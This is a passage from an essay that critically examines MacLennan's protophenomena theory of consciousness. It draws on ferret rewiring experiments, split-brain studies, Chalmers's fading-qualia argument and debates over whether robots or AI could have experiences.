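MacLennan can reject this possibility because he thinks that quality consists in relations, and that a full network would have enough of them to distinguish sight from touch. But this is a premise of his theory. The facts about colour don't establish it, because they are equally compatible with Palmer's view.

In 1996, the philosopher Martine Nida-Rümelin described what she called pseudonormal vision, a condition that may occur in real people. Two types of cone in the retina, each with its own pigment, allow us to tell red from green. In one inherited form of colour blindness, both types contain the first pigment, and in another, both contain the second. A man who inherited both conditions might have the pigments swapped. He would distinguish colours normally and call tomatoes red, but he might experience them as green.

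MacLennan cites her article but doesn't work through the case. In his terms, the swap changes the extrinsic variables, and the result depends on how the man's brain develops. If the connections adapt to the signals they receive, he should see red as others do. Otherwise, his experience would be reversed, and MacLennan's theory implies that careful questioning would reveal this, because the man would describe "green" as the intensified colour and "red" as the simple intermediate. If he gave the usual descriptions, either his experience wasn't reversed or Goethe's distinction was too weak to reveal the reversal.

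### Seeing with auditory cortex

Experiments on ferrets show that connections in the brain adapt to the signals they receive. Sharma, Angelucci and Sur (2000), in *Induction of visual orientation modules in auditory cortex*, used 17 ferrets, six of which had surgery on both sides of the brain one day after birth. The surgery removed the usual input to the auditory thalamus, which relays signals to auditory cortex, and destroyed part of the midbrain where fibres from the eyes normally end. Some of these fibres grew into the auditory thalamus instead, so signals from the eyes reached auditory cortex as it developed.

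In normal visual cortex, cells that respond to lines at the same angle lie together. The resulting map contains "pinwheels", points around which the preferred angles are arranged like spokes. The rewired auditory cortex developed a similar map, and its cells responded as selectively to particular angles as cells in normal visual cortex. But the map was less orderly, with 1.1 pinwheels per square millimetre compared with 4.5 in normal visual cortex. The long-range connections had also changed. Using a tracer, the researchers found about 12 patches of connected cells in both rewired auditory cortex and normal visual cortex, but about four in normal auditory cortex.

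In a separate experiment, Sur's group tested the behaviour of ferrets with one side of the brain rewired and the other left intact. Mind Hacks' *Lightning is always seen, thunder always heard* (2006) explains that the ferrets learned to go left when they saw a light on the intact side and right when they heard a sound. The researchers then presented a light to the rewired side. If it seemed like a sound, the ferrets should have gone right, but they went left. The group also found that ferrets could use the rewired pathway to distinguish coarse stripes from fine ones, although less sharply than with normal vision. MacLennan describes the mapping and behavioural results as if they came from the same animals with one rewired hemisphere, but the ferrets in the mapping study had surgery on both sides.

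*Against cortical reorganisation* accepts that rewired auditory cortex guided the ferrets' behaviour, because they no longer responded to the light as visual after the researchers destroyed that cortex. But it disputes the wider interpretation. The ferrets only had to detect a light, and auditory cortex might do this by applying its ordinary processing to a new kind of signal. The result with stripes suggests more than simple detection, but it doesn't show that the ferrets used the new map of angles.

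Sur told MIT News that the ferrets "behaviorally interpret" the signals as visual. MacLennan goes further, saying the tests implied that the ferrets were having visual experiences. A ferret that went left treated the stimulus as more like a light than a sound, but the test offered no third option. The ferret might have had an unfamiliar experience that didn't closely resemble either, or responded without any experience. Some people with damage to visual cortex can point to objects they say they can't see, so visually guided behaviour isn't always a sign of visual experience.

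If the ferrets had experiences, the results support MacLennan's view that connections matter more than which area of cortex is involved. More specifically, his theory also predicts that vision through the rewired map should have a somewhat different structure, because that map was less orderly than a normal one. A choice between left and right is too crude a measure to test this.

### One subject from many units

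Even if protophenomena exist, it is unclear how billions of them could make up one person's experience, a difficulty philosophers call the combination problem. It affects both panpsychism, the view that basic physical things have minds or experiences, and panprotopsychism, the view that they have only simpler properties from which experience can arise. In *Self-consciousness and personal identity in quantum panprotopsychism*, Gambini and Pullin (2025) follow Chalmers in dividing the problem into three parts, concerning how small subjects, qualities and structures combine into large ones.

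MacLennan avoids part of the problem by denying that protophenomena are little experiences. In his view, they have an elementary subjectivity but are not subjects that have to merge. He compares an experience to a chair, which is one object because its atoms hold together and move together. Similarly, he thinks consciousness is unified because its protophenomena depend densely on one another, with no need for a separate self to unite them.

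This implies that unity comes in degrees. If we weaken the links between A and B in the earlier example from 0.5 to 0.25 and keep the light at 3, A settles at 3.2 and B at 0.8. If we remove the links, A settles at 3 and B at zero, and neither affects the other. MacLennan expects the same kind of gradual separation if a surgeon cuts the connections between the two halves of the brain.

Surgeons have made such cuts to treat severe epilepsy, severing the corpus callosum, the main bundle of fibres between the hemispheres. MacLennan gives it 800 million fibres; the usual estimate is about 200 million, but the difference doesn't affect his argument. In the best-known tests, researchers briefly showed a word on the patient's left, so that only the right hemisphere received it. Because the left hemisphere usually controls speech, the patient typically said she had seen nothing, but she could pick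 out the named object with her left hand.

MacLennan concludes that the operation turns one conscious subject into two. They remain loosely connected through the brainstem and can also signal to each other outside the brain, as when one hemisphere twitches the face and the other feels it. He thinks these links differ only in degree from those between two people interacting. He also suggests that a normal brain contains several loosely connected conscious minds, and that the one controlling speech experiences the influence of the others as hunches.

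A later study, published in 2017 by the psychologist Yair Pinto and colleagues, complicates this account. They described two split-brain patients who could report objects anywhere in their field of view, in speech or with either hand, but couldn't compare objects on opposite sides. They concluded that perception was divided while consciousness remained unified. MacLennan could reply that the remaining connections preserve some unity, but he could say this about almost any result unless he specified how much connection unity requires.

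*Differential Functionalism* (2026) states a similar idea in a more testable form. It ties the structure of experience to the Jacobian, a table showing how much a small change in each part of a system affects each other part. In the three-unit example, the table has 0.5 for the links between A and B, and zero for the links between C and the other two. According to the paper, its hypothesis would fail if a patient could still give unified reports after losing every pathway between the hemispheres. Pinto's patients don't refute it, because their intact brainstems still connected the hemispheres.

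The chair comparison is also incomplete. Once we know how the atoms hold together, we have fully explained why they form one chair. But we could know all the dependencies among protophenomena and still ask why there is a subject who experiences them together. MacLennan's account explains why some experiences would belong together, provided that somebody is having them.

Gambini and Pullin think the gap results from relying on classical physics, in which the properties of a whole follow from those of its parts and their relations. In quantum physics, entangled particles form a whole with properties that don't follow from those of its parts. For example, two entangled particles can have a definite total spin although neither has a definite spin of its own. Gambini and Pullin propose that simple subjects merge when they become entangled, leaving only the subject that corresponds to the whole.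 Gambini (2025), in *Quantum panprotopsychism and a consciousness-centered universe*, adds that this would explain why experience seems continuous although the brain consists of separate cells.

Unlike the chair, the entangled system in this proposal really is more than its parts. But a definite total spin isn't a point of view, so entanglement doesn't explain why the whole should be a subject either. The proposal also requires entangled states that survive in the brain and influence when neurons fire, and Gambini acknowledges that his case depends on finding evidence for them. MacLennan's account of unity needs only the ordinary connections that neuroscientists already study.

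## Whether a robot could feel: physical make-up and the functionalist objection

MacLennan thinks physical make-up may matter to experience in the way it matters to being liquid. Water is liquid because its molecules take up space and attract one another at close range. Other substances can be liquid if their molecules do the same, even if they differ from water in other ways. On this view, activity sites have protophenomena because of some physical property that nobody has identified. For a robot, the question is whether artificial parts could share this property.

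Comparing consciousness to liquidity favours robots, because many substances can be liquid. In *How to resist the Fading Qualia Argument*, the philosopher Mogensen (2025) describes a biological theory on which consciousness is more like water. Water is the liquid phase of H2O, so another clear, drinkable liquid wouldn't be water. Similarly, the theory holds that consciousness is a certain organization of neural tissue, so the same organization in silicon wouldn't be consciousness. MacLennan doesn't rule this out, since he accepts that the relevant property could be specific to neurons.

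### Candidates in the brain

MacLennan's working hypothesis, taken from the neuroscientist Karl Pribram, puts the activity sites in the dendrites. Pribram noted that signals in the dendrites vary by degrees, whereas a neuron either fires or doesn't. He linked consciousness to the graded signals, partly because the most automatic reflexes seem to involve the least mind. The sites would then be synapses, and intensity might correspond to the flow of neurotransmitter. To apply this to a robot, we would need to know whether all neurotransmitters have protophenomena or only some. If only some do, we would have to find out what sets them or their receptors apart, and whether the robot's parts share it.

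The membrane potential, the voltage across a cell's outer membrane, is another graded quantity. If the sites are the cell bodies of neurons and intensity corresponds to this voltage, a robot might need only a device in which the same electrochemical processes occur. Representing the voltage as a number in a computer's memory presumably wouldn't be enough. But the cell may also have to be biological, in which case no such device would work.

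Norman Cook, by contrast, links experience to firing. When a neuron fires, several hundred thousand channels open in its membrane where the impulse starts, briefly connecting the fluids inside and outside the cell. Cook describes this as the cell sensing its surroundings, and he thinks feelings are stronger when more neurons fire together. He assigns information processing to the dendrites, where Pribram puts experience. For a robot, it would matter whether opening any boundary is enough, or whether the boundary must belong to a living cell that is keeping itself distinct from its environment.

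In a more controversial proposal, Johnjoe McFadden holds that firing neurons create an electromagnetic field that influences when neurons fire, and that the brain needs this feedback to process information. He associates the experiences we can report with the part of the field that affects motor neurons. MacLennan points out that the field could contain activity sites or carry influences between sites in neurons, so that protophenomena would depend on one another more diffusely than the brain's wiring suggests. An ordinary chip also produces a field, but engineers try to stop stray fields from disturbing its computations. A robot might therefore need quite different hardware.

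MacLennan estimates how many sites the field could hold, using a result of the physicist Dennis Gabor. Gabor showed that a signal of limited extent and bandwidth can carry only a limited number of independent units of information, which he called logons. For the cortex, this number is roughly its area divided by the area of the smallest patch the field can distinguish. McFadden puts the field's resolution at finer than 1 mm. With a resolution of exactly 1 mm and a cortical area of 2,200 square centimetres, the calculation is

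2,200 cm² / (0.1 cm)² = 220,000 logons

At 0.1 mm, the result is 22 million sites. Even this is only about 1/450 of the 10 billion protophenomena at the low end of MacLennan's estimate for a whole conscious state. Since he thinks a single phenomenon typically consists of millions of protophenomena, 220,000 sites would be too few for one phenomenon, and 22 million would be enough for only a few. So the field is unlikely to contain all the activity sites, unless phenomena are much smaller than he supposes. He allows that neurons could have sites as well.

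The field still has supporters. Pockett, whom MacLennan cites, concludes that it is the only one of three rival approaches left intact. *Qualia and Phenomenal Consciousness Arise From the Information Structure* (2022) also identifies the field as the physical basis of experience. It starts from the facts that experience is absent in a dead brain and severely reduced after serious injury to the thalamus. These facts support a basis in nervous tissue, but a dead brain has no working synapses or nerve impulses either, so they don't favour the field over the other candidates.

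*Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism* (Seth, 2025) summarizes a newer proposal about membranes by the biochemist Nick Lane. Lane suggests that the voltage across a bacterium's membrane tracks the bacterium's condition, and so could be a physical basis for feeling. Mitochondria, which supply our cells with energy, descend from bacteria and have similar membranes. Lane thinks that mitochondria produce fields strong enough to influence neurons, and that anaesthetics work by disrupting the processes that generate these fields. But even if anaesthetics act on mitochondria, they might remove experience by preventing neurons from working normally, which could happen wherever the activity sites were.

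### Protophenomena everywhere

David Chalmers's candidate, physically realized information spaces, isn't tied to any part of a neuron. The same information processes that we describe in physical terms from outside may be experience for the system itself. MacLennan thinks this fits his view that protophenomena have intensities but no qualities of their own. Chalmers's proposal would also extend protophenomena well beyond brains. When a receptor on a cell's surface binds a chemical, it changes state and affects what the cell does next, so the receptor could be an activity site. Bacteria have receptors too, and might therefore have protophenomena.

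MacLennan doesn't explain why he finds this candidate the most "intriguing and parsimonious". Presumably it is because a single principle would cover neurons and artificial parts, with no extra law for living tissue. But this kind of simplicity is weak evidence, especially when the principle implies that protophenomena exist in countless things that show no sign of experience.

If every physical process is fundamentally an information process, as the physicist John Wheeler proposed with the phrase "it from bit", then all fundamental physical processes may have protophenomena. MacLennan calls this panprotophenomenalism and distinguishes it from panpsychism, which he treats as the much stronger claim that consciousness itself is everywhere. A billion unconnected switches might have a billion protophenomena, but none would depend on any other, so they wouldn't form an experience.

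A working computer is a harder case because its parts do affect one another. MacLennan replies that consciousness also requires protophenomena to act in a sufficiently coherent and structured way, but he admits that we understand the required structure very poorly. He can therefore deny that panprotophenomenalism implies that every computer is conscious, but he has no test to show which ones aren't.

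MacLennan is more confident about a robot that carries out the functions of consciousness, such as deliberate control and awareness of its own body. He writes that if information is enough for protophenomena, experience in such a robot "would seem to be inevitable". The paper concludes more cautiously that experience would be very likely.

Even the cautious version claims more than his theory supports. A conventional processor could carry out these functions a few instructions at a time, but its parts would then interact in a very different pattern from neurons. MacLennan ties the structure of experience to physical connections among activity sites, so the hardware of the robot at the cliff would still matter.

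### Replacing neurons one at a time

If activity sites need special physics, a robot could have the same functional organization as a person and still feel nothing. Chalmers (1995) argues against this in *Absent Qualia, Fading Qualia, Dancing Qualia* by defending the principle of organizational invariance, which holds that any two systems with the same functional organization have the same kind of experiences. A description of this organization gives the number of parts, the possible states of each, how these states depend on one another and on inputs, and how outputs depend on the states. It omits what the parts are made of, but must be detailed enough to determine how the system would behave.

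Suppose that you are watching a noisy basketball game, and that a silicon robot with your organization experiences nothing. Surgeons replace one of your neurons with a chip that responds to every input just as the neuron did, then replace another, until your brain is entirely silicon. Your behaviour never changes, but at some point your experience has to disappear.

If experience disappears all at once, replacing a single neuron makes the difference between vivid experience and none. Surgeons could turn your experience off and on by swapping that neuron for its chip and back. Chalmers thinks this is very unlikely, because it would require an abrupt jump unlike anything in the known laws of nature.

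If experience fades gradually, there is a halfway case, which Chalmers calls Joe. Joe sees pale pink where you saw bright red and hears a distant rumble where you heard a roar, but he still talks about the vivid uniforms and complains about the noise. He is rational and attentive, yet wrong about almost everything he experiences. Chalmers finds this so implausible that he concludes experience wouldn't fade at all, and that the silicon robot would be conscious too.

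He presents this as an argument from plausibility, not a proof. Some people with brain damage are blind but insist they can see. He replies that their reasoning is impaired, while Joe's is as good as yours. As Mogensen reports, the philosopher Ned Block objects that Joe's introspection is plainly malfunctioning. Calling Joe healthy because his functional organization is intact assumes that this organization is all that matters, which is the point in dispute.

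### A reply from MacLennan's premises

MacLennan doesn't discuss this argument in his 2007 paper, so the following reply is a reconstruction. In his theory, the dependencies among protophenomena determine the quality of an experience, and the activity sites determine whether the protophenomena are present. Suppose chips can do everything neurons do except have protophenomena.

In the earlier example, two neighbouring patches of the visual field, A and B, settled at intensities of 4 and 2. If surgeons replace B's site with a chip, the chip still computes the value 2 and still influences A, so A stays at 4 and is as bright as before. But B is gone from experience, and the 2 is no longer the intensity of anything in it. The 2 becomes an extrinsic variable in the equation for A, like the light falling on the eye.

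So Joe's experience would lose one unit after another rather than simply become dimmer, and the remaining units would have fewer relations to give them their qualities. MacLennan writes that people would rarely notice a change in one protophenomenon, and explains that noticing a change means that it causes you "to behave differently". Joe's behaviour never changes, so in this sense he wouldn't notice the loss.

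This reply is consistent, but MacLennan uses this sense of "notice" for a change in one unit among millions, which he compares to one pixel in a detailed image. The reply is much less convincing for someone who has lost half his experience. Chalmers objects that a rational person ought to be able to tell, and defining noticing behaviourally doesn't make Joe's failure any less strange.

The reply also weakens MacLennan's method. If Joe can lose half his experience and still describe it in the same careful detail, even a trained observer's description doesn't show whether the protophenomena are there. A volunteer with perfect replacement chips in her visual cortex would report normal vision whichever candidate was right. Chalmers similarly says of such experiments that we already know what the volunteer would report. MacLennan regards the identity of the activity sites as an empirical question,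 but this reply removes the most direct evidence about whether chips can be sites.

Mogensen resists the argument without implying that Joe is mistaken about his experience. He supposes that an experience is a single pattern of activity across the brain. Replacing neurons with chips preserves the pattern but makes it less clear that the pattern is still *brain* activity. Similarly, if you replaced a bronze statue of Aristotle bit by bit with gold, at some point it would be unclear whether it was still a bronze statue, but it would never become a statue of anyone else. In Joe's case, it is indeterminate whether he has the original vivid experience, but he definitely doesn't have a faded one.

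This solution doesn't fit MacLennan's theory, in which each protophenomenon has its own elementary subjectivity. Suppose the surgeons start with all the neurons that handle vision. On Mogensen's view, the remaining neurons wouldn't produce a separate experience without sight. But on MacLennan's, the protophenomena of sound, touch and thought would still be present and connected. Joe would be conscious and see nothing, yet insist that he could see, which is the sort of case Chalmers finds incredible.

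If information is enough for protophenomena, MacLennan can avoid the problem by agreeing with Chalmers that experience doesn't fade. Even then, the chips might have to copy more than each neuron's outputs. A neuron can have thousands of synapses, and if these are the activity sites, a chip could reproduce the neuron's firing without a separate state for each synapse. Joe's behaviour would stay the same, but many of his protophenomena would disappear. To preserve them, the surgeons would have to copy the brain at the level of its activity sites, and nobody knows what level that is.

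Chalmers has a second argument, against duplicates whose experiences differ from the original's. He imagines surgeons installing a silicon copy of part of your visual system, with a switch between the copy and the original. If the copy produced blue experiences where the original produced red, your colours would flip back and forth without your noticing. MacLennan has his own reason to reject such differences, since a copy that had protophenomena would also preserve the dependencies that determine colour. The experiences could still differ if the intensities of protophenomena differ in kind with the chemistry of the site.

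Brains may also be too complicated to replace in this way. Seth gives the example of nitric oxide, a signalling chemical that passes freely through cell membranes, so a chip would have to detect it in an impractical number of places. Some nerve impulses seem to protect neurons from a build-up of harmful chemicals, which ties the neurons' signalling to their metabolism. Chalmers can reply that if silicon can't do what neurons do, there are no silicon duplicates, and his principle is still true. But this makes the principle less useful for judging robots. The robot at the cliff isn't a part-by-part copy of any animal, so even a sound argument about duplicates wouldn't show that it felt afraid.

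### Do protophenomena explain anything?

If a neuroscientist could predict everything a person says and does from the activity sites alone, protophenomena may seem unnecessary. MacLennan accepts that protophenomena don't fully determine how experience changes, because sensory input, alcohol and strokes affect it from outside.

MacLennan replies that a complete physical theory would still leave out experience, and with it "a substantial body of evidence". His theory treats a protophenomenon and its activity site as two aspects of one reality, so he could add that the protophenomenon isn't a second cause competing with the physical one, although he doesn't make this point in his reply.

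Whether MacLennan's answer works depends on what counts as evidence. Physics can in principle explain everything people say about their experience, but it leaves something out if the experience itself is evidence, as he believes. This defence still doesn't help him choose between the candidates for activity sites, because every candidate predicts the same words and actions for a person and an exact silicon duplicate.

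### Life or computation

Researchers still disagree about whether consciousness depends on what a system is made of. In December 2025, Stephen Fitz stated a substrate-free hypothesis, which holds that consciousness doesn't require any particular material. Mogensen cites an expert report's conclusion that people could realistically build conscious AI systems in the near term if consciousness requires only the right causal relations.

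Seth argues for biological naturalism, the view that only living systems are conscious, though not necessarily all of them. He points out that computers are designed so that their software can be separated from their hardware, whereas a neuron's activity is closely tied to keeping itself alive. He also connects emotional experience to the brain's regulation of the body. In *The Mythology Of Conscious AI* (2026), he again presents consciousness as more likely a property of life than of computation.

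Seth allows that a machine might be conscious if it were alive in the relevant sense, and he doesn't claim that life must be based on carbon. His strongest evidence shows that brains are hard to separate from their biology. This is a good reason to doubt that a digital computer could duplicate a brain exactly, but it doesn't show that experience needs the features a computer would miss. In *Defining Biological Naturalism*, a commentary on Seth's article, Kleiner adds that most of the properties Seth explores might not be unique to living systems. If so, an engineer might be able to build them into a machine that wasn't alive, and consciousness would be like liquidity, a property that different substances can share.
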